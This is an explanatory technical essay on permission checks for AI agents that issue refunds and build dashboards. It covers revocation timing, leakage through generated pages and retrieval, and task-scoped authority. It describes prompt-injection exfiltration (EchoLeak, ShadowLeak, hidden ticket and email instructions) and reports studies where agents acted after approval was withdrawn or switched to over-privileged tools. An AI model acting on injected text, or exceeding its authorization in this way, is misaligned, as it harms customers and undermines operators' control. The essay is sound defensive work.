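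Cedar can also compare two versions of a rule set and find a request that one allows and the other denies. In an example from Cutler and colleagues, a rewritten rule was supposed to stop interns from creating task lists, but the comparison found a request showing that it also stopped them from seeing lists they owned. An administrator could run the same comparison before accepting a rewrite of the refund rules, particularly if an agent had drafted it.

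### A relationship in Zanzibar and OpenFGA

Zanzibar is Google's permission system for products including Drive, Calendar and YouTube. Pang, Cáceres and colleagues, in *Zanzibar*, described it at a conference in 2019. It stores permissions as *relation tuples*, each of which links a user or group to an object. OpenFGA is an open-source system based on the same model. Its rules for the retailer's regions might be:

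```
type user
type region
  relations
    define support: [user]
type order
  relations
    define region: [region]
    define can_refund: support from region
```

The retailer would then store two facts: `user:priya` is `support` for `region:west`, and `region:west` is the `region` of `order:8841`. To check whether Priya has `can_refund` on the order, OpenFGA looks up the order's region and then looks for her among that region's support staff. If Priya moves to East, an administrator deletes the first fact, and she loses access to every order in West.

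These tuples contain no amounts, so the refund service would compare the $60 with the two limits itself. nate's code for a similar check at a gateway takes the user from the verified token and the object from the request.

### A rule inside the database

Row-level security applies a rule to every row that a query touches. In PostgreSQL, a widely used database, the retailer could write:

```
ALTER TABLE orders ENABLE ROW LEVEL SECURITY;

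CREATE POLICY own_region ON orders
  USING (region = (SELECT region FROM staff
         WHERE login = current_setting('app.viewer')));
```

At the start of each transaction, the refund service sets `app.viewer` to the name in the verified token. If a developer forgets to filter a query by region, Priya still gets only West's orders. A similar rule on the refunds table could use a `WITH CHECK` clause to reject a new refund above her limit. If someone turns on row-level security but writes no rules, ordinary accounts get no rows.

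This protects against a forgotten filter but not against hostile SQL, because code that can run any query on the connection can also change `app.viewer` to "daniel". If an agent writes the queries, each viewer needs a separate database account, or the service should accept only fixed queries with values filled in. The service must also clear the setting when a transaction ends, because the next request on a shared connection may come from someone else. It should not connect as an administrator or as the table's owner, since PostgreSQL exempts both from these rules by default.

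### Permissions that change while the page is open

Suppose Priya opens the panel at 9:00, her manager removes her refund permission at 9:05, and she clicks to issue a refund at 9:20. Whether the refund goes through depends on where the service reads her permissions from.

| Source of the permission | How long the old permission works |
|---|---|
| What the page displayed at 9:00 | Until she reloads or closes the page |
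| A role in a one-hour token issued at 9:00 | Until 10:00 |
| A decision that the service saved at 9:04 for five minutes | Until 9:09 |
| A fresh read for each request | Until 9:05 |

Only the last row satisfies the guarantee. A shorter token lifetime reduces the delay but doesn't remove it. The simplest design uses the token to identify Priya and the app, and reads her role, region and limit from the retailer's records for every refund.

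Some services save permissions anyway because reading them is slow. They can listen for *revocation signals*, which are messages sent when somebody's access changes. Zanzibar offers its clients an ordered stream of permission changes that they could use this way. A signal may arrive late, so saved permissions still need an expiry time. For emergencies, AWS gives one `forbid` rule that stops every call through a gateway and another that disables only the refund tool.

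Sending the signal to the agent is not enough. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, gave five models tasks that ended in a change to a local service, with instructions to make the change only while they still had approval. Partway through, the test withdrew the approval or changed a fact on which it depended. The figures for three of the models, out of 36 runs in each condition, were:

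| Model | Unauthorized changes with no signal | With a notice | With a tool for checking the status |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 | 0 | 22 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 | 10 | 32 |

The notices helped a great deal, but Gemma still made ten unauthorized changes. The status tool helped only when a model used it, which Sonnet did in 12 of its 36 runs. The service in these runs did not enforce the current approval itself.

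A system with copies of its permissions around the world also has what Pang and colleagues call the "new enemy" problem. Suppose Lena removes Priya from a shared case file and then asks Daniel to add a customer's bank details. If a server uses an old copy of the permissions to control access to the updated file, Priya can read the bank details even though Lena removed her before Daniel added them.

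Zanzibar prevents this with a token called a *zookie*, which contains a timestamp:

1. When Daniel saves the bank details, the application asks Zanzibar whether he may do so.
2. Zanzibar checks the latest permissions and returns a zookie with a later timestamp than Lena's change.
3. The application stores the zookie with the new version of the file.
4. When Priya tries to open that version, the application sends the zookie, and Zanzibar must use permissions at least that recent.

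Priya therefore can't read the bank details. She might still read the old version briefly after her removal, because its zookie lets the check use older permissions. Zanzibar's design allows this so that most checks can use a nearby copy of the permissions. This may be reasonable for something Priya could read a few seconds ago, but a refund needs the latest permissions, as in step 2.

### Joining the check and the write

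Even a fresh read leaves a gap between the check and the write. The refund service might read Priya's permission a tenth of a second before her manager removes it, and then save the refund. Engineers call this a *time-of-check to time-of-use* flaw. *Mind the Gap* (2025) lists the classic defences, including combining the check and the use in one indivisible operation. It argues that these defences don't transfer directly to agents, because an agent plans differently each time and mixes tool calls with reasoning. That objection mostly doesn't apply to the refund panel, because any planning ends before the request arrives, and the check and the write are both ordinary code in the refund service.

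The pseudocode closes the gap by locking Priya's permission record. If her manager tries to change the record during the transaction, the change waits until the transaction ends. Any change therefore takes effect either before the check, in which case the refund fails, or after the refund is complete. Locking one record may not be enough if her permission depends on several records, or on a ban that somebody might add. The retailer can then use the database's *serializable* mode, which guarantees the same result as running the transactions one at a time, cancelling some if necessary.

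This only works if the permissions and the refunds share a database. Zanzibar doesn't require its check to be in the same transaction as the application's write, so a short gap can remain between them. Santos-Grueiro proposes a *reservation* for such cases. The permission service issues a single-use grant for the exact refund, and the refund service marks the grant as used in the same transaction that saves the refund. However, revoking the permission doesn't cancel the grant, which stays valid until it expires. With a five-second grant, Priya's refund could go through about five seconds after she lost her permission, or slightly longer if the two services' clocks differed. The retailer would have to accept that exception to the guarantee or make the reservation revocable.

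In another of Santos-Grueiro's tests, coding agents fixed a bug and tried to publish the result, but the release owner had withdrawn the permission to publish since the agents read it. A publishing service that checked only whether the code and its destination were unchanged published all twelve unauthorized releases from GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5. A service that checked the permission as part of publication released none of them. That result follows from the service's design, but the first service's result is good evidence that a check for changed data doesn't detect changed permissions.

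Actions that an approval never covered may be a more common fault than changes made after approval. Santos-Grueiro also collected 17 published and corrected flaws in three agent products, Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code. In five, an approval remained valid after something such as a script or policy changed. In the other twelve, nothing had changed, but the product carried out something the approval had never covered, such as a command with hidden arguments. Santos-Grueiro used strict rules to select for approval problems, so these counts aren't rates, but they show why the refund service must check the exact order and amount as well as the time.

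The card payment can't be part of the database transaction, because the card processor is a separate company. The refund service might save a payment instruction first and have another program send it a moment later. Santos-Grueiro places the decision at the last point where the system can still withhold the action, which here is just before the program contacts the processor. That program should check permission again if the instruction has been waiting. A company might reasonably count the refund as executed when the service accepts it if the delay is under a second, but it should not if the instruction waits overnight.

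### Batches, retries and queued jobs

If Priya selects 40 orders and clicks once, the service has to check 40 refunds. It can approve some and reject others, which is more useful for unrelated refunds, or it can reject them all if one fails, which suits changes that only make sense together. Either way, each check must account for the earlier refunds in the batch, or two $60 refunds on a $100 order would both pass.

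A batch can also reveal a badly written limit. Three $90 refunds on one order each fall below a $100 limit. If the company meant $100 per order or per day, it has to write that into the rule, and the service has to add up the earlier refunds inside the transaction.

If the service saves a refund but its reply gets lost, the panel can't distinguish this from a failure, so it sends the request again. To avoid paying twice, the panel gives each refund a request number, and the service saves that number with the refund. When request r-501 arrives a second time from Priya, the service returns the original result. If r-501 arrives with a different amount, the service refuses it. The card processor needs a similar number, or the program that sends payments could send the same payment twice.

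A queued job should store who asked and exactly what they asked for, and the service should check their permission again when the job runs. Storing only the word "approved" is unsafe. In one of the OpenClaw flaws, a queued action ran even though somebody had since tightened the policy.

A service can also wrongly accept an action when different approvals pass different tests, so it must find one approval that passes them all. In a version of Santos-Grueiro's example, Daniel approves a $400 refund on version 7 of an order. The order changes to version 8, and he approves the refund again but then withdraws that second approval. If the service checks separately for a live approval and for an approval for the current version, the first approval passes one test and the second passes the other, even though Daniel has no live approval for version 8.

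### When the decision service fails

If the refund service can't get a decision, it should refuse the refund. Pang and colleagues consider refusal unavoidable when authorization is missing, which is partly why they set a high availability target for Zanzibar. They report that over three years it answered more than 99.999 per cent of test requests within its time limits, with less than two minutes of global downtime per quarter. A small company's decision service will probably be less reliable.

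Using the last saved decision during an outage would keep the panel working, but it could also let Priya issue refunds after she has lost permission. A company might accept that risk for reading a product catalogue, but is unlikely to accept it for sending money. It could instead run the decision point inside the refund service, which would then not have to contact a separate service for each decision but would still need access to current permissions.

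The log should distinguish "no decision" from "denied". After a denial, Priya may need to ask her manager for a higher limit. After an outage, she only needs to retry with the same request number, in case the first attempt succeeded.

### How long the check takes

Published measurements suggest that evaluating the rules takes very little time, and that getting current data takes longer.

| What was measured | Median | 99th percentile |
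|---|---|---|
| Cedar, document-sharing example | 0.004–0.005 ms | under 0.01 ms |
| OpenFGA, same example | 0.089–0.219 ms | 0.283–3.012 ms |
| Zanzibar, live checks that allowed data over ten seconds old | about 3 ms at peak | about 20 ms at peak |

The Cedar and OpenFGA figures come from Cutler and colleagues, who loaded all the rules and data into memory before timing the checks. They acknowledge that OpenFGA's in-memory store is mainly for debugging and isn't optimized, so the comparison is weak evidence of how the two would perform in production. The Zanzibar figures include fetching data, but they don't apply directly to refunds because a refund needs the latest permissions, and checks on data less than ten seconds old often require a slower trip to another region.

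Santos-Grueiro measured a check that the service completes together with the write. Compared with a simpler authorization check, it added less than a millisecond on average to an operation that took 47 to 57 milliseconds. Surapani and colleagues estimate tens to hundreds of milliseconds per call for a system that also evaluates the agent's task and the origin of each argument. Binding a refund to Priya requires neither evaluation, and she is unlikely to notice a 20-millisecond check after a click.

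Long lists are harder to check quickly. If the panel checks each of 100 orders separately, and each check has an independent 1 per cent chance of being slow, about 63 per cent of page loads will include at least one slow check. Pang and colleagues faced this problem with search results, which can need tens to hundreds of checks. When a database read is slow, Zanzibar sends the same read to a second server and uses whichever answer arrives first. For the order list, the retailer has the easier option of letting a row-level rule filter all 100 orders in one query.

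## Can the interface show data its viewer may not read?

On Monday Lena asks the agent for a panel that lists the customers with the most refunds. The agent queries the orders database through her account, which covers every region, and writes the results into the page:

```
<h2>Most refunds this month</h2>
<li>R. Osei (West)       $310</li>
<li>M. Lindqvist (East)  $295</li>
<p>Most of the rise comes from two East accounts.</p>
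```

Priya may read customer records only for West. When she opens the panel on Tuesday, her browser receives the whole page, including the name and total of Lindqvist, an East customer. Lena was allowed to read those records on Monday, and Priya is allowed to open the panel. Priya's session never requests an East record, so there is no request for a server to refuse. The panel therefore shows Priya data she could not have looked up herself, even though the binding guarantee holds for every action.

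An agent can also leave data in less obvious places, such as the options of a drop-down menu, a default value or a comment in the code. The sentence about East accounts is the hardest kind to remove afterwards, because it has no region label that a program could filter on, as it could with list items marked "East".

There are four main remedies, which follow in rough order of strength.

### Sending queries without data

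The agent can write a query and leave an empty space for its result. When Priya opens the panel, the server runs the query with her permissions, and she gets only West's customers.

The agent should then compose the panel from column names and invented rows. If it has read real records, it may put Lindqvist's name in a filter, and the query itself will disclose it.

This means the server has to repeat the work for each viewer, which is a problem for slow calculations. The agent can't comment on figures it has never read, so any commentary has to come from a template or from a model that writes it separately for each viewer. Lena and Priya will also see different numbers under the same heading, so "Total refunds" should become "Total refunds in the regions you can see".

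The query should also be fixed, with only values filled in. *Plaintext Recovery Against Post-Filtering Access Control* (Espiritu and Cash, 2026) showed that a database that applies its row or document filters after the search can leak hidden data to someone who can send it flexible queries.

### Filtering what the model reads

Suppose the panel has a box where Priya can ask why refunds are rising. Such a box usually uses *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG), in which software searches the company's documents and adds the best matches to the model's prompt. The search ranks documents by relevance, so an East complaint could come first even if Priya may not read it. Since the model may repeat anything in its prompt, the software has to filter out documents she may not read before adding the matches to the prompt.

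Arceo and Narsing (2026), in *Securing the Agent*, write the condition for a question *q*, a user *u* and a set of documents *D* as:

> {*d* ∈ *D* : relevance(*q*, *d*) > *θ* and *P*(*u*, *d*) = permit}

Here *θ* is the minimum relevance and *P* is the access policy. They tested the policy with three invented departments (finance, engineering and legal), each with 100 documents. In each setup, they sent 300 questions from one department about another's documents and 90 prompts containing injection attacks.

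| Test | Unauthorized text retrieved, no filter | With filter |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about another department | 98–100% | 0% |
| Injection prompts | 62–80% | 0% |

The high rates in the first column come from questions designed to match forbidden documents, so they don't estimate leaks in everyday use. The zeros follow from the design if every document's owner is recorded correctly and the sign-in system identifies the user correctly, so the experiment checks that the code does what the design requires. The experiment also worked at the level of whole departments, which is coarser than Priya's region. Filtering in the client also gave zeros, but a tampered client could skip the filtering.

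The filter added about 19 milliseconds to a search, a small delay compared with the seconds the model took to answer. Running the filter after the search instead of during it caused a more serious problem. With 100 passages in the collection, the top five results contained all the relevant ones. With 50,000, they contained only 0.2 per cent of them. Other departments' passages filled the list of best matches, and the filter then removed them. No restricted passages leaked, but the user got almost no results. A database that applies the permission filter during the search avoids this.

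Another option is to give each user a separate search index. *HONEYBEE* (2025) found that this could take over 50 times as much storage as one index per role, while making searches less than twice as fast.

Budigi and Sirigiri (2026), in *Beyond Similarity Search*, compared filters in application code with filters in the database. Over 1,000 simulated queries, the application filters leaked data in two and the database filters in none. Two leaks in a simulation of filter bugs are weak evidence of how often real systems leak. The timings are more useful. A search limited by customer group and category took 0.46 milliseconds in a single database and 1.77 milliseconds when split between two tables, so checking permissions need not make a search slower.

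A company could instead ask a language model to judge which documents a user may see. *ARBITER* (2025) reports 85 per cent accuracy for this approach on synthetic roles and acknowledges that the approach isn't ready to deploy. Even much higher accuracy would not be enough. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) point out in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* that if a check is right 99 per cent of the time, attackers can search for inputs in the other 1 per cent and exploit them.

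Low leak rates can also be misleading. *MemArena* (2026), a benchmark for personal memory assistants, found that the assistants withheld protected facts because they did not have them, not because they applied a permission. In the one search system whose retrieval it could audit, the right record was missing from the top ten results for 76.7 per cent of the protected questions. A fair test must therefore also confirm that an entitled user gets the answer.

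### Labels that follow the data

Filtering by viewer doesn't help when an agent has already read both regions' records for Lena and is about to publish a page. *Information-flow control* attaches a label to each piece of data and carries it into whatever the software makes from that data. The label can be the set of people who may read it. When the agent combines two sources, the result gets the intersection of their labels:

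| Sources used | Who may read the result |
|---|---|
| West customers | Lena, Priya, Daniel |
| West and East customers | Lena, Daniel |
| Both, plus Lena's private staff notes | Lena |

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, an agent design from Microsoft that enforces such labels in ordinary code. Before a tool sends data anywhere, FIDES checks that the data's label includes everyone who can read the destination. If the panel were published through such a tool, FIDES would refuse to put the East list on a page that Priya can open.

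The difficulty is that nobody can tell which parts of a prompt influenced a model's answer, so the answer has to take the combined label of everything the model read. One East record would then restrict the whole panel, including its headings. FIDES avoids much of this as follows:

1. A tool returns the East list with the label {Lena, Daniel}.
2. Because reading the list would narrow the conversation's label, FIDES stores it in a variable and gives the model only the variable's name.
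3. The model can place the variable in a page without reading it.
4. If somebody has to read the list, a second model with no tools does so, and its answer keeps the restricted label.

The agent can still publish the West list to Priya, because the model has never read the East list. FIDES can also record how much an answer can reveal. A company might let Priya see a yes-or-no answer to "Did refunds rise overall?" but withhold a written summary.

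With its policies on, FIDES stopped every attack in AgentDojo, a benchmark of agent tasks that includes injection attacks. It also completed 8 per cent more tasks than a simpler agent with OpenAI's GPT-4o model, and 16 per cent more with o1. With the policies off, attacks succeeded again, and FIDES's extra steps reduced performance by 6.3 per cent compared with the simpler agent. These results concern injected instructions, so they are only indirect evidence about pages published to the wrong viewers.

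FIDES tracks data that moves directly from one place to another, but not what somebody can infer from the agent's choices. Suppose the agent prepares a notice for West's staff, then reads the East records, and sends the notice only if an East account is under investigation. The notice contains no East data, but Priya can infer from its arrival that there is an investigation. Costa and colleagues accept this gap because closing it would rule out too many useful actions.

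Their approach also assumes that the user is honest, and *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) notes that systems of this kind trust the planning model and the tools as well. FIDES labels the user's message as public by default, so if Lena pasted the East list into her request, the agent could publish it to anyone.

The main practical drawback is that every tool must return accurate labels. Those labels also go out of date, so the panel's server should record the sources and recompute the permitted readers whenever somebody opens the page.

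### Restricting the audience

The crudest fix is to leave the data in the page and let only people who may read every source open it. Lena and Daniel could open Lena's panel, but Priya could not, even to see the West rows she is allowed to read.

*Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* (Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues, 2025) applies this rule to models that a company has trained further on its own documents. A person may use such a model only if they may read every document used in that training. The company therefore needs a group of people and a group of documents such that every person may read every document. Mathematicians call this pairing a *biclique*. Enlarging one group usually shrinks the other.

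Finding the largest biclique is computationally hard, so Bhatt and colleagues use a shortcut. They take each existing access list, collect every document that everyone on it may read, and then add anyone else who may read all those documents. Microsoft offers a version of this method in Copilot Tuning, a product for training models on company data. The retailer could use the same method to decide which panels to build, and would probably get one for each region and another for people who cover both.

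For retrieval, Bhatt and colleagues require that everyone in an interaction have permission to read each document the model receives, unless the document's owner agrees to share it. Asking a person to review the page is a weak substitute, because the reviewer may not recognize a leak. In their example, a hidden instruction in an email makes an assistant suggest meeting on 7 May, which tells the sender that a project's revenue was $7 million, while the person approving the reply sees only an ordinary date.

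### When data leaves its source

All four remedies rely on a system that knows who may read what. Lovable warns that when an app copies records into its own database, the source's rules do not follow them, and that it has no faithful way to reproduce another platform's permissions. It offers three choices:

| Choice | What the app keeps | What the company gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Store nothing | No data of its own | Links between records in different systems |
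| Store keys only | Identifiers and non-sensitive data the app generates | Local copies of sensitive fields |
| Store anything | Full copies | The source's permission check on each read |

With the first choice, the source checks permissions on every call. Lovable recommends the second for most sensitive apps. The refund panel could store "order 81542, apology email sent" and fetch the customer's name from the retailer's system when Priya opens the page. The stored entry still reveals that something went wrong with the order, so the panel should check that she may read the order before showing the entry.

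Lovable suggests storing data for pages that are slow to compute, which is where the first remedy is slowest. If the retailer did this, it could copy each row's region along with the data and write a separate rule for the copy. That is manageable for one simple rule, but the retailer would have to make every later change in both places.

Administrators make this choice by writing their preference in the custom Knowledge feature, which Lovable describes as a way to "steer" it. That sounds like an instruction to the composing agent, so a company shouldn't treat it as an enforced limit without checking what the finished app stores.

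### Caches, containers, logs and outbound calls

A *cache* is a temporary copy that saves a server from repeating work. If the panel's server ran the refund query for Lena and saved the answer under "refunds, October", it might give Priya the same answer later. To prevent this, the name of the saved copy has to include the viewer or the exact permissions used to get the result. Saved conversations have the same problem, and Arceo and Narsing recommend checking permissions again at every turn.

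Snowflake describes a related risk in its app service, where one *container* (an isolated environment for running a program) serves everyone who uses an app. A bug in how the app separates sessions could show one user's results to another, even if the database checked both users correctly. A container for each viewer would give stronger separation but cost more to run.

An app's author may also receive the data, because anything the app reads with its viewer's permissions passes through the author's code. Lena's code could save Daniel's finance records somewhere she can read them without his knowing. Restricted caller's rights limit this exposure but don't protect the data the app needs.

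Logs can expose data without anyone intending it. Snowflake collects the logs of all these apps in one table and doesn't control what a developer writes to them. If an agent fixing a bug adds a line that logs query results, and nobody removes it, anyone who can read the table can read those results. Snowflake advises administrators to treat access to the table like access to any other sensitive data. The panel could log an order number and a decision without the customer's details.

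An app may also send data outside the company. Administrators can reduce this risk by limiting the app's network connections to named hosts, but they can't eliminate it. Snowflake warns that an app can always use SQL queries to send data to an external service, regardless of its network restrictions and most role restrictions.

### EchoLeak

In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found a flaw they called EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search a user's emails and files. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reports that Copilot could read the emails and files that its user could read. An outsider with no access to them sent the user an email containing hidden instructions. When the user later asked Copilot a question, it retrieved the email along with internal material and produced an answer that leaked some of that material to the outsider, without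 the user having to click anything.

A filter based on the user's permissions would not have prevented this, because the user was allowed to read everything Copilot retrieved. The data then went to an outsider who was not allowed to read it, and nothing checked the outsider's permissions first.

Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, so customers had nothing to install, and disclosed it in June. It reported no evidence that anyone had used the flaw against customers. The fix closed the route that Aim Security had demonstrated. Reddy and Gujral also describe changes that remove certain links and images from external content, and options reported to keep outside messages out of Copilot's context in some cases. Those options may also exclude information the user needs.

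Microsoft has since published other Copilot disclosure flaws, including *CVE-2026-42824* and *CVE-2026-26129 M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability*, and has fixed both. The public entries are too brief to show whether the attacks worked the same way.

In ShadowLeak, a similar flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research, the request came from OpenAI's servers. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that the user's browser records might therefore contain no trace of it. A sandbox around the refund panel would not stop that kind of leak either, because the agent's server would send the data. The retailer would have to put the check on that server and treat any outside address as a reader with no right to customer records.

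## Can authority be cut to the task, below what the viewer holds?

Daniel types into the retailer's chat, "Refund $60 on order 9020, the kettle arrived cracked." The agent looks up the order, reads the customer's ticket and sends the refund through the panel in Daniel's session. That session can refund up to $500 on any order, the most that Daniel's limit and the panel's both allow. If a line hidden in the ticket leads the agent to send $480 to another customer instead, the refund service approves it, because Daniel may refund that much himself.

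Sharma, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond OAuth*, give a similar example. A company may let an agent spend up to $500 at a time, but a user who tells it to pay $100 has not agreed to a payment of $499. Closing this gap takes a third limit, which covers only the task:

> effective authority = viewer's permissions ∩ app's permissions ∩ task's permissions

The only refund in the task's set is a single $60 payment on order 9020. The service would decide as follows:

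| Request | Daniel's limit | Panel's limit | Task's limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $60 on order 9020 | Within | Within | Within | Allowed |
| $90 on order 9020 | Within | Within | Outside | Refused |
| $480 on order 9177 | Within | Within | Outside | Refused |
| A second $60 on order 9020 | Within | Within | Outside | Refused |

To refuse the last request, the service has to record that the task has already used its one refund, much as it records the use of a token that is valid for a single call.

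Like the panel's limit, a task limit can only take permissions away, so even a badly chosen one can't break the binding guarantee.

If Daniel fills in the form himself, his entries already specify the order and the amount. The task limit matters more when an agent chooses some of the steps between his instruction and the payment. The narrowable tokens described earlier can carry this limit to the refund service, but a person or a program has to determine the limit.

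### Can the model keep to the limit by itself?

The easiest arrangement would be to tell the agent to use no more authority than the task needs. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) tested what agents do when they have the choice. They built 544 scenarios across eight areas of work, including databases, healthcare and education. In each scenario the agent had a task and six tools, three with ordinary permissions and three with broader ones. Any one of the six could finish the task alone, so the agent never needed a broader tool. Two language models and then human reviewers checked this.

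The tools were simulated. Each ordinary tool returned a temporary error, such as a lost connection, on the first call and worked on the second. The broader tools always worked immediately. The agent had five turns, and Yang and colleagues counted its behaviour as over-privileged if it used a broader tool before trying every ordinary one.

In one scenario, a user asked the agent to enrol a student in a biology course. The agent, running on the small model Qwen3-4B, chose an ordinary enrolment tool and got an error with an instruction to retry. It switched to an administrator's tool that bypassed the enrolment rules, although it had two other ordinary tools left.

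Six of the eleven models in the main test were over-privileged in more than 30 per cent of scenarios. Qwen3-8B had the highest rate, at 64.9 per cent, while Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10 per cent. Errors made the problem worse. GPT-5.2 chose a broader tool immediately in only 5 scenarios, but in 13 more after trying one ordinary tool and in another 35 after trying two.

The test made it easy to escalate because the agent's instructions said it could try other tools after a failure, and the broader tools never failed. The rates therefore don't predict how often agents would escalate at a company whose ordinary tools usually work. But the agents used authority they didn't need even though no attacker was involved in any of these scenarios.

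Yang and colleagues then tried three remedies. The first was an existing method that trains agents to refuse harmful requests. It cut the harmfulness score of Ministral-8B from 67.4 to 10.5 per cent and that of Qwen2.5-7B from 41.9 to 6.7 per cent. But learning to refuse harmful requests evidently did not teach the models to choose narrow tools for legitimate ones. Ministral's rate of over-privileged tool use fell only from 68.8 to 62.5 per cent, and Qwen's rose from 50.4 to 60.7 per cent.

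Security instructions helped more. Yang and colleagues told agents to prefer the tools with the fewest permissions, avoid elevated access unless they needed it, and retry at the same level before moving up. The rates fell, but the effect weakened once the ordinary tools began to fail and the instructions were most needed.

Training aimed at this problem helped most. The models learned from 1,994 examples of agents staying with ordinary tools, then practised in a simulation that rewarded this behaviour. Qwen3-8B's rate fell from 64.9 to 27.0 per cent, with little change in its scores for general knowledge and mathematics. The best of the three trained models, a version of Qwen3-4B that reasons before answering, still had a rate of 18.9 per cent. In both the simulation and the test, an ordinary tool fails once and then works, so the models may partly have learned that pattern.

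These agents only had to cope with errors. An attacker can study an agent's defence and rewrite the injected text until something gets through, which security researchers call an *adaptive* attack. Christodorescu and colleagues warn that a defence can remain brittle against such attackers if it relies on the model to recognise and ignore malicious instructions. Zhang, Su and colleagues (2025) say in *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* that several common measures offer limited protection, including paraphrasing outside text, marking it off with delimiters and running a detector over it. A model that tends to stay within the task is still useful because it causes fewer refusals and mistakes, but the $60 limit needs to be enforced by software that the ticket can't influence.

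### Progent's rules on tool calls

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, put a checker between the agent and its tools. A language model reads the user's request and writes a policy, and ordinary code compares each tool call with it. For Daniel's request, the policy might be:

```
allow read_order    when order == 9020
allow read_ticket   when order == 9020
allow create_refund when order == 9020 and amount == 60
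```

Progent blocks any call that matches no rule. It returns a message explaining the refusal, so the agent can carry on with the rest of the task.

For some tasks, an agent learns what access it needs only as it works. In Shi and colleagues' example, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. The list requires reading recent emails and posting a summary to Slack, which nobody could have anticipated from the request alone. Progent therefore lets the model propose a new policy as information comes in. An *SMT solver*, a program that checks whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once, then compares the new policy with the old one.

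If the new policy allows any call the old one did not, Progent treats the change as an expansion and requires approval. Otherwise the change takes effect immediately. Replacing "amount == 60" with "amount <= 100" would be an expansion, since it would allow a $61 refund. Adding a condition that the refund must go to the card that paid for the order would narrow the policy. If a deceptive ticket leads the model to propose a wider policy, the solver will still classify the change as an expansion.

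Approval for a policy expansion can come from a person or from a rule for particular tools, or Progent can accept or reject all expansions automatically. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) criticises Progent because hostile text in a tool's result may cause an update that loosens the policy. The solver is a good answer to that criticism only if the approval step rejects bad expansions, so a person who approves everything removes the protection.

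A company can also write standing rules that apply to every task. Progent evaluates these first and consults the task's policy only for calls that those rules neither allow nor forbid. If the retailer's administrator wrote a standing rule that allows refunds of up to $500, Progent would approve a $480 refund without checking Daniel's $60 limit. The administrator should instead forbid refunds above $500 and leave smaller ones to the task's policy.

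Progent checks only calls that pass through it, so the refund service must still make its own check. Shi and colleagues also exclude attacks that stay within the task's permissions, such as text that persuades a shopping agent to choose one valid product over another.

### MiniScope's search for the smallest scopes

MiniScope, a 2025 system from Zhu and colleagues, automates the choice of which OAuth scopes a task needs. According to *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026), it starts from the fact that some scopes contain others. For example, permission to manage orders may include permission to read them. MiniScope then assigns costs and solves an *integer program*, a calculation that picks whole items to minimize total cost under given conditions.

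Suppose the retailer has three scopes: one for reading orders, with a weight of 1; one for creating refunds, with a weight of 3; and a general support scope that contains both, with a weight of 9. Daniel's task requires reading an order and creating a refund. The two narrow scopes are the better choice because they have a lower total weight, 4, than the general one.

The choice is less clear when neither of two scopes contains the other. An agent that needs a customer's email address might get it with permission to read either all customer records or all orders. Containment can't determine which scope is smaller, so the choice depends on the costs, which depend on somebody's judgement. *Incomparable Minima* observes that the MiniScope paper doesn't discuss whether its best answer is unique. Yang and colleagues avoided the same difficulty by discarding scenarios in which reviewers could not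 clearly tell which tools had more privilege.

Even the smallest scope that lets the agent create refunds would cover more than Daniel's request. Sharma and colleagues argue that finer scopes can't fix this. A service would need a separate scope for each combination of recipient and amount, and some amounts don't exist until the task is under way.

### PAuth's grants for one task

Sharma and colleagues propose a different arrangement, called PAuth, in which the service works out what call to expect from the user's task. Their main example is a bank payment of a quarter of a credit-card balance. At the retailer, Daniel might ask for a refund of a quarter of what the customer paid for order 9020:

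1. Daniel signs the text of the task, and PAuth sends it to the order service and the refund service.
2. A language model at each service translates the text into a short program in a restricted language. Ordinary code then reduces the program to the calls that service should receive. For the refund service, that is a refund on order 9020 for the order's price divided by four.
3. The agent asks the order service for the price. The service returns $240 in a signed *envelope*, which also records where the number came from.
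4. The agent sends a $60 refund with the envelope. The refund service checks the signature, divides 240 by 4 and compares the result with the requested amount.

If the agent requests $61 or names another order, the refund service prompts Daniel to confirm that exact refund. The agent can't forge the price because it doesn't have the order service's signing key. It also can't change the task without invalidating Daniel's signature.

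The model at each service receives the task and the descriptions of the available tools, but not the customer's ticket, so an instruction in the ticket can't affect the translation. If the model produces a program that breaks the language's rules, the service has it retry up to twice. If those attempts also fail, the service authorizes nothing for the task unless the user approves it.

PAuth can't check a value that a model has to extract from free text. If Daniel asked the agent to refund "whatever she paid for the repair, according to her ticket", the refund service would have no trusted way to calculate the amount, so it would have to ask him. Or the agent could read the ticket first and rewrite the task with "$45" highlighted, for Daniel to check before signing.

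The approach also reduces privacy, because each service receives the text of the whole task. If Daniel's request mentioned a customer's illness, the order service would receive that too. Sharma and colleagues accept this because a service can't compare a call with a task it hasn't received. They also assume that the task is unambiguous, that the user reads it carefully, and that the service's model translates it correctly.

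They compare their design with the more detailed OAuth requests of RFC 9396, which they say would require a separate approval for each call. That is a serious drawback when a task takes five calls and some of the amounts come from earlier steps, but not when Daniel wants one refund and knows the amount.

### A task as an object in the permission system

A company can also store a task in the permission system it already has. *Intent, Not Just Permissions* shows how to do this with a relationship-based permission service sold by Auth0, which published the paper. When a user named Carla asks an agent to schedule a meeting, a language model lists the tools the request needs. The application then stores three facts: the agent is assigned to this task, Carla started it, and the task may use the calendar tool. Before each tool call, the application checks for a chain of facts linking the agent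 to the tool. It deletes the facts when the task ends.

Auth0 warns that the relationship check does not verify who started the task, so the application has to check that separately.

The other problem is that the tool check in the sample code specifies the agent and the tool but not the task. If one agent is preparing a report for Daniel while handling a refund for Priya, the check for the report will also find the refund tool, because the refund task is still live. The agent therefore has both tasks' tools while working on either one. The retailer could prevent this by giving the agent a separate identity for each task or by including the task in the check.

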